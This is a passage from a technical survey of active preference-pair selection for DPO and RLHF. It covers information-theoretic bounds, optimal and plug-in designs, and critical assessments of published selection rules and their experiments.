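If A wins with probability $p$, one label carries $p(1-p)$ of information about the reward difference. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.16 when A wins 80% of the time and 0.0099 when A wins 99% of the time, so one label on an even match is as informative as about 25 labels on the 99% pair. The information about the parameters is $p(1-p)\,g g^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the parameters. A pair is therefore useful when its outcome is uncertain and changing the parameters changes the reward difference between its two responses.

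### The upper and lower bounds

Han and colleagues proved that, once $n$ is large enough, the gap satisfies with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}_n) \le \frac{C_{\mathrm{ub}}}{n}\, \mathrm{tr}\left(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $J$ is the RLHF objective, $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the model trained on $n$ labels and both matrices take their values at the true parameters. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions it covers and leaves zeros elsewhere. They also proved a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, averaged over a range of possible true parameters. In the simplest case the trace is a sum over directions, with each direction's importance to the policy divided by how well the labelled pairs cover it.

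The first of the proof's three steps expresses the gap in terms of the parameter error. The derivation of DPO showed that a model falls short of the best objective value by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the best model. If the parameters are off by $\Delta$, the gap is therefore about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^\top I \Delta$.

The second step bounds that error for DPO. Because the labels are random, the gradient of the loss at the true parameters isn't zero. Its covariance is at most $\Sigma_D/(4n)$, since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds a quarter. The curvature of the loss is at least a constant times $\Sigma_D$. The error in the fitted parameters is roughly the random gradient divided by this curvature, so its covariance is of order $\Sigma_D^\dagger/n$. Typical parameter errors therefore shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the gap, which is quadratic in them, shrinks as $1/n$.

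The last step shows that no other method could do much better with the same pairs. It uses the Van Trees inequality, which limits how accurately any procedure can estimate a parameter from a given amount of information. Since $n$ labels supply at most $n\Sigma_D/4$ of information, the limit has the same form as DPO's error. The limit applies to every method that fits the same family of models to those labels, so switching from DPO to IPO could improve only the constant.

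The two bounds have the same form, but their constants can differ greatly. For models that are not log-linear, $C_{\mathrm{ub}}$ contains the number of learnable directions divided by the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 directions and a 5% chance of failure, that factor alone is 20,000. A design with a slightly lower trace therefore has a better guarantee but not necessarily a smaller error. The bounds also replace $p(1-p)$ by its largest and smallest possible values, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a pair whose responses are equally likely to be preferred from one where the preference is almost certain.

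An older result is tighter on both points. Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues derived a trace criterion that retains $p(1-p)$ for logistic models, with upper and lower bounds that agree even in the leading constant (*Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2015). However, the criterion measures how well the fitted model predicts labels across the pool, not how well a policy performs, and the result requires a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have.

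### Two directions

Suppose the model has only two things to learn, and each pair informs it about one of them. An error in the first direction is nine times as costly as an equal error in the second. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the matrices are diagonal, with entries 9 and 1 in $I$ and $p$ and $1-p$ in $\Sigma_D$. The criterion becomes

$$\frac{9}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

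| Share of labels on the first direction | Criterion | Labels needed, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.3 | 187% |
| 50% | 20 | 100% |
| 75% | 16 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 100% |
| 99% | 109 | 545% |

The best share is 75%, because the optimal shares are proportional to the square roots of the importances, here 3 to 1. With the same constant for each design, this split needs 20% fewer labels than an even one to reach the same error, 800 instead of 1,000. Making the shares proportional to the importances themselves, 9 to 1, is no better than splitting evenly.

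For $d$ independent directions with importances $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the number of labels needed to reach a given error is proportional to $d\sum w_i$ under an even split and to $\left(\sum \sqrt{w_i}\right)^2$ under the best design. The second quantity is at least $\sum w_i$, so the best design needs at least $1/d$ as many labels as an even split. The saving approaches a factor of $d$ only if nearly all the importance lies in one direction. With two directions, selection can at most halve the number of labels.

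Choosing pairs at random from a pool can be much worse than splitting them evenly. If only 1% of the pairs in the pool inform the model about the first direction, the criterion for random choice is 901, which is 56 times the best value. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a similar example for linear regression, in which one direction accounts for almost the whole pool and each of the other $d-1$ appears with probability $1/d^2$. With $m$ labels, the error is $d/m$ under random choice and below $4/m$ under a good design, so for $d = 100$ the good design's error is at least 25 times smaller.

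Even then, the error falls as $1/m$. A better fixed design changes the constant but not the rate, so it saves the same proportion of labels at every level of performance.

The example also shows why the theory has to assume coverage. If all the labels go to the first direction, the pseudo-inverse has a zero for the second, and the criterion falls to 9. This is lower, and so nominally better, than the value for the best design, although the model learns nothing about the second direction. Han and colleagues exclude such designs by assuming that $\Sigma_D$ is positive in every learnable direction.

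### Designing with the reference model

The best design depends on the true parameters, which the developer doesn't know before collecting labels. Han and colleagues substitute the reference model's parameters and minimise the same trace. They argue that the KL penalty keeps the best model near the reference model, so a design that suits one should roughly suit the other.

They prove that this plug-in design's criterion is at most $C^2$ times the best possible value, where $C$ depends on the distance between the reference model and the best model. If $C$ were 1.1, the criterion would be at most 21% above the best possible value. If $C$ were 3, the design could need nine times as many labels. They don't calculate $C$ for any language model, and one of its factors stays above 1 even if the two models coincide. The proof also assumes that every possible design covers every direction, but a design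 that always picks the same pair doesn't.

In the two-direction example, if the importances estimated from the reference model are 1 and 9 but the true values are 9 and 1, the plug-in design puts 25% of the labels on the first direction. It then needs 87% more labels than an even split.

How close the best model is to the reference model depends heavily on $\beta$. The best model multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. At DPO's usual setting of 0.1, the best model may mostly produce responses that the reference model rarely produces, and the directions that matter for it may differ from those that matter for the reference model.

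Another solution is to begin with a pilot round of labels. Chaudhuri and colleagues label a small random sample, estimate the parameters from it, and use the estimate to choose what to label in a second, final round. The leading term of the error then matches the lower bound, so when labels are plentiful, updating the choices more than once would bring no further gain. In their example of logistic regression, though, the pilot round has to grow faster than the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a language model unless a few features capture most of what it has to learn.

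### Experiments with the plug-in design

Han and colleagues first compared four ways of choosing pairs in simulations that satisfy their assumptions: the best design, the plug-in design, a uniform choice over all pairs, and a rule that draws responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model. The plug-in design came close to the best one. Uniform choice improved with more labels but was less efficient than the plug-in design, and the probability-weighted rule did poorly. That rule resembles the common practice of comparing two responses sampled from the model, and it uses most of its labels on a few likely responses. In one of the two simulations the responses had similar rewards, which keeps the best model close to the reference model and favours the plug-in design.

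For language models, they could not calculate $g$ over all the parameters, so they represented each response by the model's internal activations at its last token and used the difference between the two responses' vectors instead.

The film-review experiment trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, the design picked 175 prompts from 1,000, each with two responses. In the other, it picked one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. The baselines took the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses to each prompt in the second, which was effectively random because each run used a newly generated pool. Over 30 runs of the prompt test and 80 of the response test, the plug-in design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baselines. The experiment tested only one labelling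 budget, so it can't show how many labels the design saves.

The larger experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. The design selected either 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset, at three sampling temperatures. The plug-in design had the higher win rate in all six comparisons.

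The baseline in this experiment was weaker because it used the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the dataset. The dataset combines dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and if the file groups them by type, the baseline had a different mixture of topics. A random subset would have been a fairer comparison. Using half or more of the pool also limits how selective a method can be. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

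The experiment also did not reduce the number of labels used to train the final model. Before DPO, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses from the whole training split, so both the selected and the baseline model started from a model that had already learned from the labels on all 160,800 pairs.

### The assumptions behind the 1/n rate

Realisability is the assumption that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best model exactly and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this assumption, all designs with adequate coverage lead to the same model, and the choice of pairs affects only how quickly DPO reaches it. If no setting is exact, different designs can lead to different models. The gap between the trained model and the best one may then stop shrinking before it reaches zero, and a design that narrows the gap faster at first may end up with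 a worse model.

The error of offline methods depends on how well the collected responses cover those of the best model. Han and colleagues make a stronger coverage assumption, that every prompt has two responses that differ along every learnable direction. Even a simple table with separate entries for each prompt violates this assumption, because responses to one prompt give no information about the entries for another.

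The bounds also apply only to large datasets, because the minimum $n$ grows with the number of parameters. The film-review experiment used only 175 labels, while GPT-2-large has hundreds of millions of parameters. The design's success there is evidence that the criterion is a useful heuristic, but it doesn't test the theorem.

### When earlier answers can change the order of growth

Choosing each pair based on earlier answers can improve sample efficiency by more than a constant factor if the labels are perfectly reliable. Suppose an annotator has to rank eight responses, never makes a mistake and has transitive preferences, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Merge sort compares the responses in four pairs, merges the pairs into two sorted groups of four and then merges the two groups. These stages take at most 4, 6 and 7 comparisons, for a total of at most 17.

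A list of comparisons fixed in advance must include all 28 distinct pairs to guarantee the correct ranking. Transitivity can fill in a missing comparison only if a third response ranks between the two, so only a direct comparison can determine the order of neighbours. The developer doesn't know beforehand which responses will be neighbours. Drawing pairs at random with replacement takes about 110 draws on average to cover every pair.

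| Responses to rank | Merge sort, at most | All distinct pairs | Random draws to see every pair, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 28 | 110 |
| 32 | 129 | 496 | about 3,400 |
| 128 | 769 | 8,128 | about 78,000 |

The number of comparisons merge sort needs to rank $K$ responses grows roughly as $K\log K$, while the number of pairs grows as $K^2$. In the table, merge sort's saving over comparing every pair rises from a factor of 1.6 to more than 10. Under the theory of Han and colleagues, a better fixed design would save a constant proportion.

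The advantage of numerical scores over pairwise labels also depends on how the pairs are chosen. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate that learning the order of $K$ solutions to a problem takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ binary labels if the pairs are sampled, compared with $K$ scores. For eight solutions, they put the advantage of scores at about 24 times. The advantage is only about twofold against merge sort, which uses earlier results to choose each pair and needs 17 comparisons if the labels are perfect.

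Noise weakens the case for sorting. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 17 are right is only 17%, and one early mistake can misplace several responses. Repeating questions solves this but requires more comparisons. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) shows that with a constant error rate the number of comparisons still grows as $K\log K$, but its formula multiplies that number by 2.3 for 10% errors, 4.4 for 20% and 10.5 for 30%.

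Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic, because Bradley-Terry labels are least reliable for close pairs, and a long ranking contains many neighbouring responses that are close. Identifying the better response by majority vote with 95% confidence takes about 65 labels if it wins 60% of the time and about 6,800 if it wins 51% of the time.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, show how much adaptive selection can reduce the number of labels needed to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed set. Their example has $d$ unrelated pairs, with a reward difference of 1 in all but the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its labels across all the pairs until it has resolved the last one, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their rule subtracts the estimated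 reward difference from the width of the interval, so it stops labelling a pair once the winner is clear. It needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ labels. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the number of labels from 10,000 to 200.

The remaining $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the near-tie, and no choice of pairs avoids it in this example. A developer may not need to determine which of the two responses is better, because confusing responses of nearly equal quality reduces the trained model's reward very little. A selection rule designed to predict every winner can therefore use most of its labels on distinctions that hardly matter for training a good policy.

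Intransitive preferences cause a different problem. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three preferences, so merge sort will infer the wrong answer for at least one unlabelled pair. More labels on the pairs already compared won't reveal the mistake.

Sorting also needs several comparisons per prompt. The maths experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that new prompts are more valuable than extra pairs on old ones. If so, a developer will often buy only one label per prompt and have no earlier labels on the same responses to sort by.

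## Early selection rules for DPO

A developer with only one label per prompt has nothing to sort, but can still choose which prompt to label next. From 2024 onwards, researchers proposed selection rules for DPO and RLHF that re-rank the remaining candidates after each batch of labels. These rules use different criteria for which pairs are worth labelling, and one of the first picks the pairs that several later ones would leave until last.

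### Pairs the model is most certain about

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, built selection into the DPO training loop with a method called APL. Each round begins with a random sample of prompts. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, a rule ranks the pairs, and GPT-4 labels the top 128. Training then restarts from the original model and runs DPO on all the labels collected so far.

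They tried two rankings. The first scores a prompt by the entropy of the model's answers, estimated from $N = 8$ sampled responses:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. Long answers raise it too, because the log-probabilities add up over tokens. The second ranking scores a pair by the absolute difference between its implicit rewards, written $\hat r$:

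$$\left|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\right|$$

A combined version keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest reward difference.

A large difference means that the model is confident about which response is better. Selecting such pairs is unusual, because most active learning methods select examples on which the model is unsure. Muldrew and colleagues argued that DPO makes its largest changes when the model has ranked a pair confidently but wrongly, which should happen often early in training.

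They tested the rules on two tasks. GPT-2 (774 million parameters) completed film reviews with a positive sentiment, and GPT-4 compared its completions with the starting model's. Pythia (805 million parameters) summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human ones. The table gives average win rates over nine runs, with standard errors of 0.3 to 1.7 points.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Reward difference | Combined |
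|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting by entropy alone made little difference. After the first batch, ranking by reward difference beat random selection by 1 to 6 points. Based on linear interpolation between the measured results, 256 selected labels on film reviews performed as well as about 450 random ones, and 512 performed as well as about 700. On summaries, 384 selected labels did better than 512 random ones, but the two-point lead is only slightly larger than its standard error.

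Selecting pairs by reward difference could not have improved the first batch. Before any training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs tie. The first 128 labels in that column are therefore effectively a random sample.

The explanation for the later gain is less convincing than the gain itself. Suppose the implicit rewards give response A a 90% chance of winning. DPO's weight on the label is 0.1 if A wins and 0.9 if it loses, while a tied pair gets 0.5 either way. Confident pairs like this one therefore get more weight on average than tied pairs only if the model ranks them wrongly more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs, but they also restarted training from the original model in every round, which resets all the weights to 0.5.

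A simpler explanation may be that two nearly identical responses can't have very different implicit rewards. The rule therefore avoids pairs of near-duplicates, from which the model would learn almost nothing.

The random baseline was fair because it used the same loop and equally fresh responses. But the combined rule needed far more computation. For summaries, it sampled eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, about 65,000 in all, to choose 128 pairs. The models were also small and the budgets tiny. Researchers retested a rule of this kind with online DPO in 2026.

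### A rare prompt that random choice misses

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) wanted a selection rule with a guarantee. Their paper, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, published in conference proceedings in 2025, starts with an example in which choosing prompts at random fails.

The example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, A and B. Two features describe each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with true weights $\theta^*$. Let $z$ be A's features minus B's, so that A's advantage in reward is $z^\top\theta^*$. All the prompts but one share the same $z$:

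$$\theta^* = \alpha\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad z_{\text{common}} = (1,\,0), \qquad z_{\text{rare}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

A is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. Suppose a developer labels $T$ random prompts, all of which happen to be common, and every label favours A. The best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. They rank A and B correctly on the common prompts but put B ahead by $\alpha/2$ on the rare one.

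Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes A win each comparison with probability $1 - 1/N$. The chance that all $T$ labels are on common prompts and favour A is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{2T} \ge 1 - \tfrac{2T}{N}$$

With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, random choice fails at least 90% of the time, and the reward on the rare prompt is 9.2 lower than it could be.

The paper calls this a constant performance gap, but that gap is for the worst prompt only. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The gap is also constant only while the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts, since a larger random sample would eventually include the rare prompt.

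Their remedy, APO, labels the pair whose reward difference is the most uncertain:

$$b = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the pairs labelled so far, $p_s$ is the current estimate of the probability that the first response in pair $s$ wins, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $H$ invertible. After each label, the method refits the weights, recalculates $H$ and picks the pair with the largest $b$. Each label shrinks the uncertainty along that pair's $z$, so the next pair chosen tends to have different features.

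In the example, the first two labels go to one common prompt and the rare prompt. If both favour A, the best fit is exactly $\theta^*$, because the two feature differences add up to a vector in its direction. Fitting to 500 random labels usually doesn't recover $\theta^*$.

Das and colleagues prove that the gap on the worst prompt falls roughly as $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$ for $d$ features and $T$ labels. Here $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. If reward differences can be as large as 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, which multiplies the bound by about 12. In their own example, $\kappa$ is about $N^2$, so the bound is uninformative until the budget reaches something like 100 million labels, and it doesn't explain why the rule succeeds there with two labels.

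A real set of prompts resembles the example if it contains a rare kind of prompt for which the preferences learned from the common kind are wrong. For instance, the fuller answer might win on thousands of ordinary questions, while a refusal should win on a handful of dangerous requests. The rare kind must be very rare for random labels to be likely to miss it. If it makes up 1% of the prompts, 500 random labels will miss it less than 1% of the time, but at 0.1% they will miss it 61% of the time. The failure would barely change average quality, so the example matters most where a single bad answer could do serious harm.

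A static rule can avoid this failure. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes one that uses the pairs' features to choose a well-spread subset before labelling begins. The rule computes this subset with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for constrained optimisation.

The practical version of APO is static too. To save computation, Das and colleagues dropped the factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ from $H$ and took the features from a frozen model. The ranking then depends on neither the labels nor the fitted weights, so a developer could compute the whole sequence of pairs in advance.

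This static version appeared to need far fewer labels. On film reviews, a GPT-2 reward model trained on 250 selected pairs from a 5,000-pair dataset was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. After reinforcement learning, the language model trained with APO's reward model (500 labels) beat the one trained with the best reward model from random selection (2,000 labels) in 60% of comparisons. A sentiment classifier provided the ground truth, so the task was simpler than learning human preferences.

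The second experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, and favoured active selection by design. Das and colleagues sorted the pairs by reward difference and built a training set in which 56% were near-ties, compared with about 43% in the source data. They noted that random selection was more likely to do badly on such a set. With 2,000 labels each, the model trained on actively selected pairs beat the random baseline by 60 to 40. Both experiments trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, so they provide no direct evidence about DPO.

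### D-optimal design at the last layer

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted the same geometry to DPO. They treat the model as log-linear, which amounts to training only the last layer of the network on fixed features. Let $z_i$ again be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$. The curvature of the DPO loss over a set of pairs $S$ is

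$$\nabla^2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta^2 \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

The curvature doesn't depend directly on which response wins, so a developer can estimate a pair's contribution before collecting its label. The reference model does affect the curvature, because $p_i$ comes from the implicit rewards.

A D-optimal design chooses pairs to maximise the determinant of this matrix. The larger the determinant, the smaller the volume of the region in which the true parameters plausibly lie. Finding the best subset is a hard combinatorial problem, so Kveton and colleagues add one pair at a time. If $H$ is the curvature accumulated so far plus a small constant on the diagonal, adding pair $i$ multiplies its determinant by $1 + s_i$, where

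$$s_i = \beta^2\, p_i(1-p_i)\; z_i^\top H^{-1} z_i$$

Their method, ADPO, labels the pair with the largest $s_i$, updates $H$ and periodically refits the model. In experiments, they refitted it only when the number of labels reached 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and scored 256 random candidates at each step instead of the whole pool. A second version, ADPO+, filters pairs that already have labels.

The score has an extra factor of $p_i(1-p_i)$ for the candidate itself, which APO's measure of uncertainty lacks. A pair therefore scores low when the model's predicted preference probability $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1, even if the pair's features are unusual. APL instead favours pairs with a small $p_i(1-p_i)$.

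A determinant weights every direction in parameter space equally, whether or not errors in that direction affect the model's output. In the earlier two-direction example, a D-optimal design would split the labels evenly, whereas the trace criterion would assign more of them to the more important direction.

Kveton and colleagues prove that, with $n$ labels and $d$ features, the largest error in any pair's estimated reward difference shrinks as $d/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a sufficiently diverse pool and at most one label per prompt. With 1,000 features, $d/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 1 only after a million labels, and an error of 1 would turn an even match into a predicted 73% win. This rate is usual for statistical estimates, so the bound doesn't imply that the method needs fewer labels than random selection.

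### Uncertainty from the model's own gradients

DPO normally changes many layers of a model, not just the last. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, therefore replaced fixed features with gradients, which show how each implicit reward would respond to changes in the model's parameters. Their rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r(x,y_2)$$

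where $V$ is the sum of $g g^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. If the last layer were the only trainable part, $g$ would be proportional to the feature difference and the rule would reduce to the practical version of APO. ActiveDPO differs because $g$ covers more of the network and changes as the model learns.

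A full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model contains 7 billion numbers, too many to store for thousands of responses. Lin and colleagues first train the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns small additional matrices, so each gradient is only 1–2% of the full size. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers. This random projection approximately preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, and the selection rule uses only these. Results were worse with fewer than 8,192 dimensions and did not improve with more.

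They also scale each response's gradient to unit norm so that response length doesn't affect the choice. The paper gives contradictory reasons for this step, first that unscaled gradients favour short responses and later that they favour long ones. Scaling helped on long answers to questions but made little difference on summaries.

In each round, the current model generated three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs. The rule picked 50 of these pairs, a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them, and DPO updated the language model. Lin and colleagues ran this procedure on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B.

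The ActiveDPO paper reports that its method gave higher average rewards than random choice, APL and APO across the models and datasets. For summaries with Llama-2, however, the method's lead had almost disappeared by the last round. According to the paper, selection methods are likely to perform more alike on larger models and noisier data, the conditions in which most developers work. The paper presents its results as learning curves of reward and doesn't convert them into a number of labels saved.

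The evaluation used 100 prompts per task and the same reward model that had provided the labels. APO chose from the original responses, while the other methods got fresh ones in each round, so its lower scores may reflect the older responses rather than its selection rule.

APL did well on Gemma but fell below random choice on Llama-2 after a good start. According to Lin and colleagues, selecting pairs with a large reward difference initially finds confident mistakes, but later finds mostly pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This fits the drop in later rounds, but it can't explain an advantage in the first round, when the implicit rewards are all zero.

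A separate test supports choosing preference pairs to suit the model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on two sets of examples, then trained each version on three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other.

The theory behind the rule bounds the error in the estimated reward difference by a multiple of the uncertainty score, but the proof applies to very wide, fully connected networks. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a necessary part of the proof is missing for transformers, the architecture that language models use.

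### Intervals that include zero

APO looks only at the width of the confidence interval around a reward difference. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun, which stops labelling a pair once its winner is clear, instead picks the pair with the largest

$$D(z) - \left|z^\top \hat\theta\right|$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $z^\top\hat\theta$ is the estimated reward difference. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero.

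The invented pool below shows how much the rules can disagree. The D-optimal score, $p(1-p)D^2$, ranks the pairs in the same order as $s_i$ if the interval widths come from the same $H$.

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Half-width D | Predicted chance of winning | D-optimal score | D minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 99.3% | 0.03 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 95.3% | 0.46 | 0.2 |
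| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 81.8% | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 55.0% | 0.56 | 1.3 |

APL picks pair 1, APO picks pair 2, ADPO picks pair 3, and Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 4. Both ADPO and Zhao and Jun's rule rank pair 1 last.

Zhao and Jun also analyse a more elaborate method that works in rounds and drops each pair once its winner is clear. Their guarantee depends on how difficult the particular set of pairs is, rather than on the worst case as in earlier work. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels any method needs. If no reward difference exceeds 5, the leading term of their guarantee is at most about 19 times this bound, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants.

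The other terms are much larger at realistic budgets. For the paper's synthetic test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula requires more than six million labels at 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun ran a simplified version instead.

The confidence interval in their proof is valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the labels used in the fit, a condition that adaptive selection violates. The elaborate method therefore ends by collecting new labels for all the pairs chosen in its main rounds and fitting the final model to those alone, which doubles the number of labels these rounds need. The greedy rule skips this step, so its intervals are only approximate.

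### Uncertain pairs and useful pairs

Most of these rules treat the most uncertain pair as the best one to train on, but they use "uncertain" in two senses. Annotators may be almost equally likely to prefer either response, or the model may have too little data to estimate the reward difference. More labels can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. Annotators will split evenly between two equally good responses however many people compare them, and a rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference will favour such pairs.

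Zhao and Jun compared selection rules that target different kinds of uncertainty, using Anthropic's dialogue data in batches of 50 labels and averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal design, which looks for pairs with poorly estimated differences, did well early on and then improved slowly. Choosing pairs with the smallest estimated difference did worse at first, when the estimates were unreliable, but later nearly matched Zhao and Jun's own rule, which had the highest accuracy. Which kind of uncertainty is more useful therefore depends on how many labels the developer already has.

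The experiment used only a linear reward model on a frozen Gemma 2, so it doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for DPO. In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models generally preferred the choices of the model trained with the proposed rule, though some differences were within the margin of error.

Uncertainty can also be a poor measure of which pairs would most improve the policy. Rules based on interval width favour unusual pairs by construction. Some will resemble the rare prompt in the example from Das and colleagues, but others may be garbled text or questions that no user would ask. None of the rules measures how much a better estimate would change the model's answers.

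APL is the clearest challenge to the premise that uncertain pairs are the most informative, because it beat random selection by choosing the most certain pairs. Muldrew and colleagues didn't test selecting pairs with the smallest reward differences, so we can't tell from their experiment whether uncertain pairs would have done better. APL's poor results with Llama-2 suggest that selecting certain pairs stops being useful as the model improves, but these results come from a paper proposing a competing method.

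These results could change a lot with larger labelling budgets. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels and Das and colleagues at 4,000, while UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. The experiments also don't show whether selection has to be active. They mainly compare against random choice, and the largest reduction, from 2,000 labels to 250, came from a version of APO that never used the labels to choose the next pair.

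## ActiveUltraFeedback with DPO

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine selection rules, including strong fixed ones, on the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback. The claim of a sixfold saving comes from this paper, but the rule with the best DPO score used no labels, which complicates that claim.

### The collection loop

In each round, 30 open-weight models answer each of 64 prompts. The models come from 12 families and range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. To vary the answers further, each model gets a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest.

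An ensemble of 20 small neural networks then predicts a score for each response, using features from the last layer of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. The average of the 20 predictions is the estimated score, and their standard deviation measures model uncertainty. Networks that share features and labels tend to converge on the same predictions, so the training loss penalises each network for moving away from its own random starting weights. This penalty starts weak and shrinks to almost nothing. Adding and subtracting one or two standard deviations, depending on the rule, gives each response an interval from $\underline{r}$ to $\bar{r}$.

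The selection rule uses these intervals to pick two of the 30 responses, from 435 possible pairs. A judge, Qwen 3 235B, scores both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the one with the higher average becomes the preferred response. Each score is weighted by the judge's probabilities, so a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 give a score of 4.4. This makes ties very rare. On UltraFeedback's existing pairs, the judge's choice matched the recorded preference 76.7% of the time. The ensemble trains on all the labels collected so far before the next round begins.

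The loop visits each prompt once, so the rule determines only which responses are compared, not which prompts are labelled. Every rule gets the same prompts, which makes the comparison between rules fair. Selection is active, but collection is offline because the model that DPO later trains, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT, writes none of the responses.

The ensemble also draws on earlier preference data, because the frozen model beneath it, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, was already trained as a reward model. None of the nine rules picks pairs by Skywork's own scores, so the experiment can't show how much the new labels contribute to the choice of pairs.

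### Nine selection rules

Four of the rules do not use the ensemble. Random takes any two responses. The UltraFeedback rule, named after the dataset that introduced it, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen takes the responses of Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B and marks the larger model's response as preferred, without using a judge.

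MaxMin and the UltraFeedback rule both select from responses that have already been judged, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed. Human annotators comparing two responses at a time would need at least 43 comparisons to find the best and worst of 30.

Three rules come from research on duelling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins and tries to find the best option. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is the most uncertain. For responses A and B, the highest and lowest plausible chances that A wins are

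$$\bar p = \sigma(\bar r_A - \underline r_B), \qquad \underline p = \sigma(\underline r_A - \bar r_B)$$

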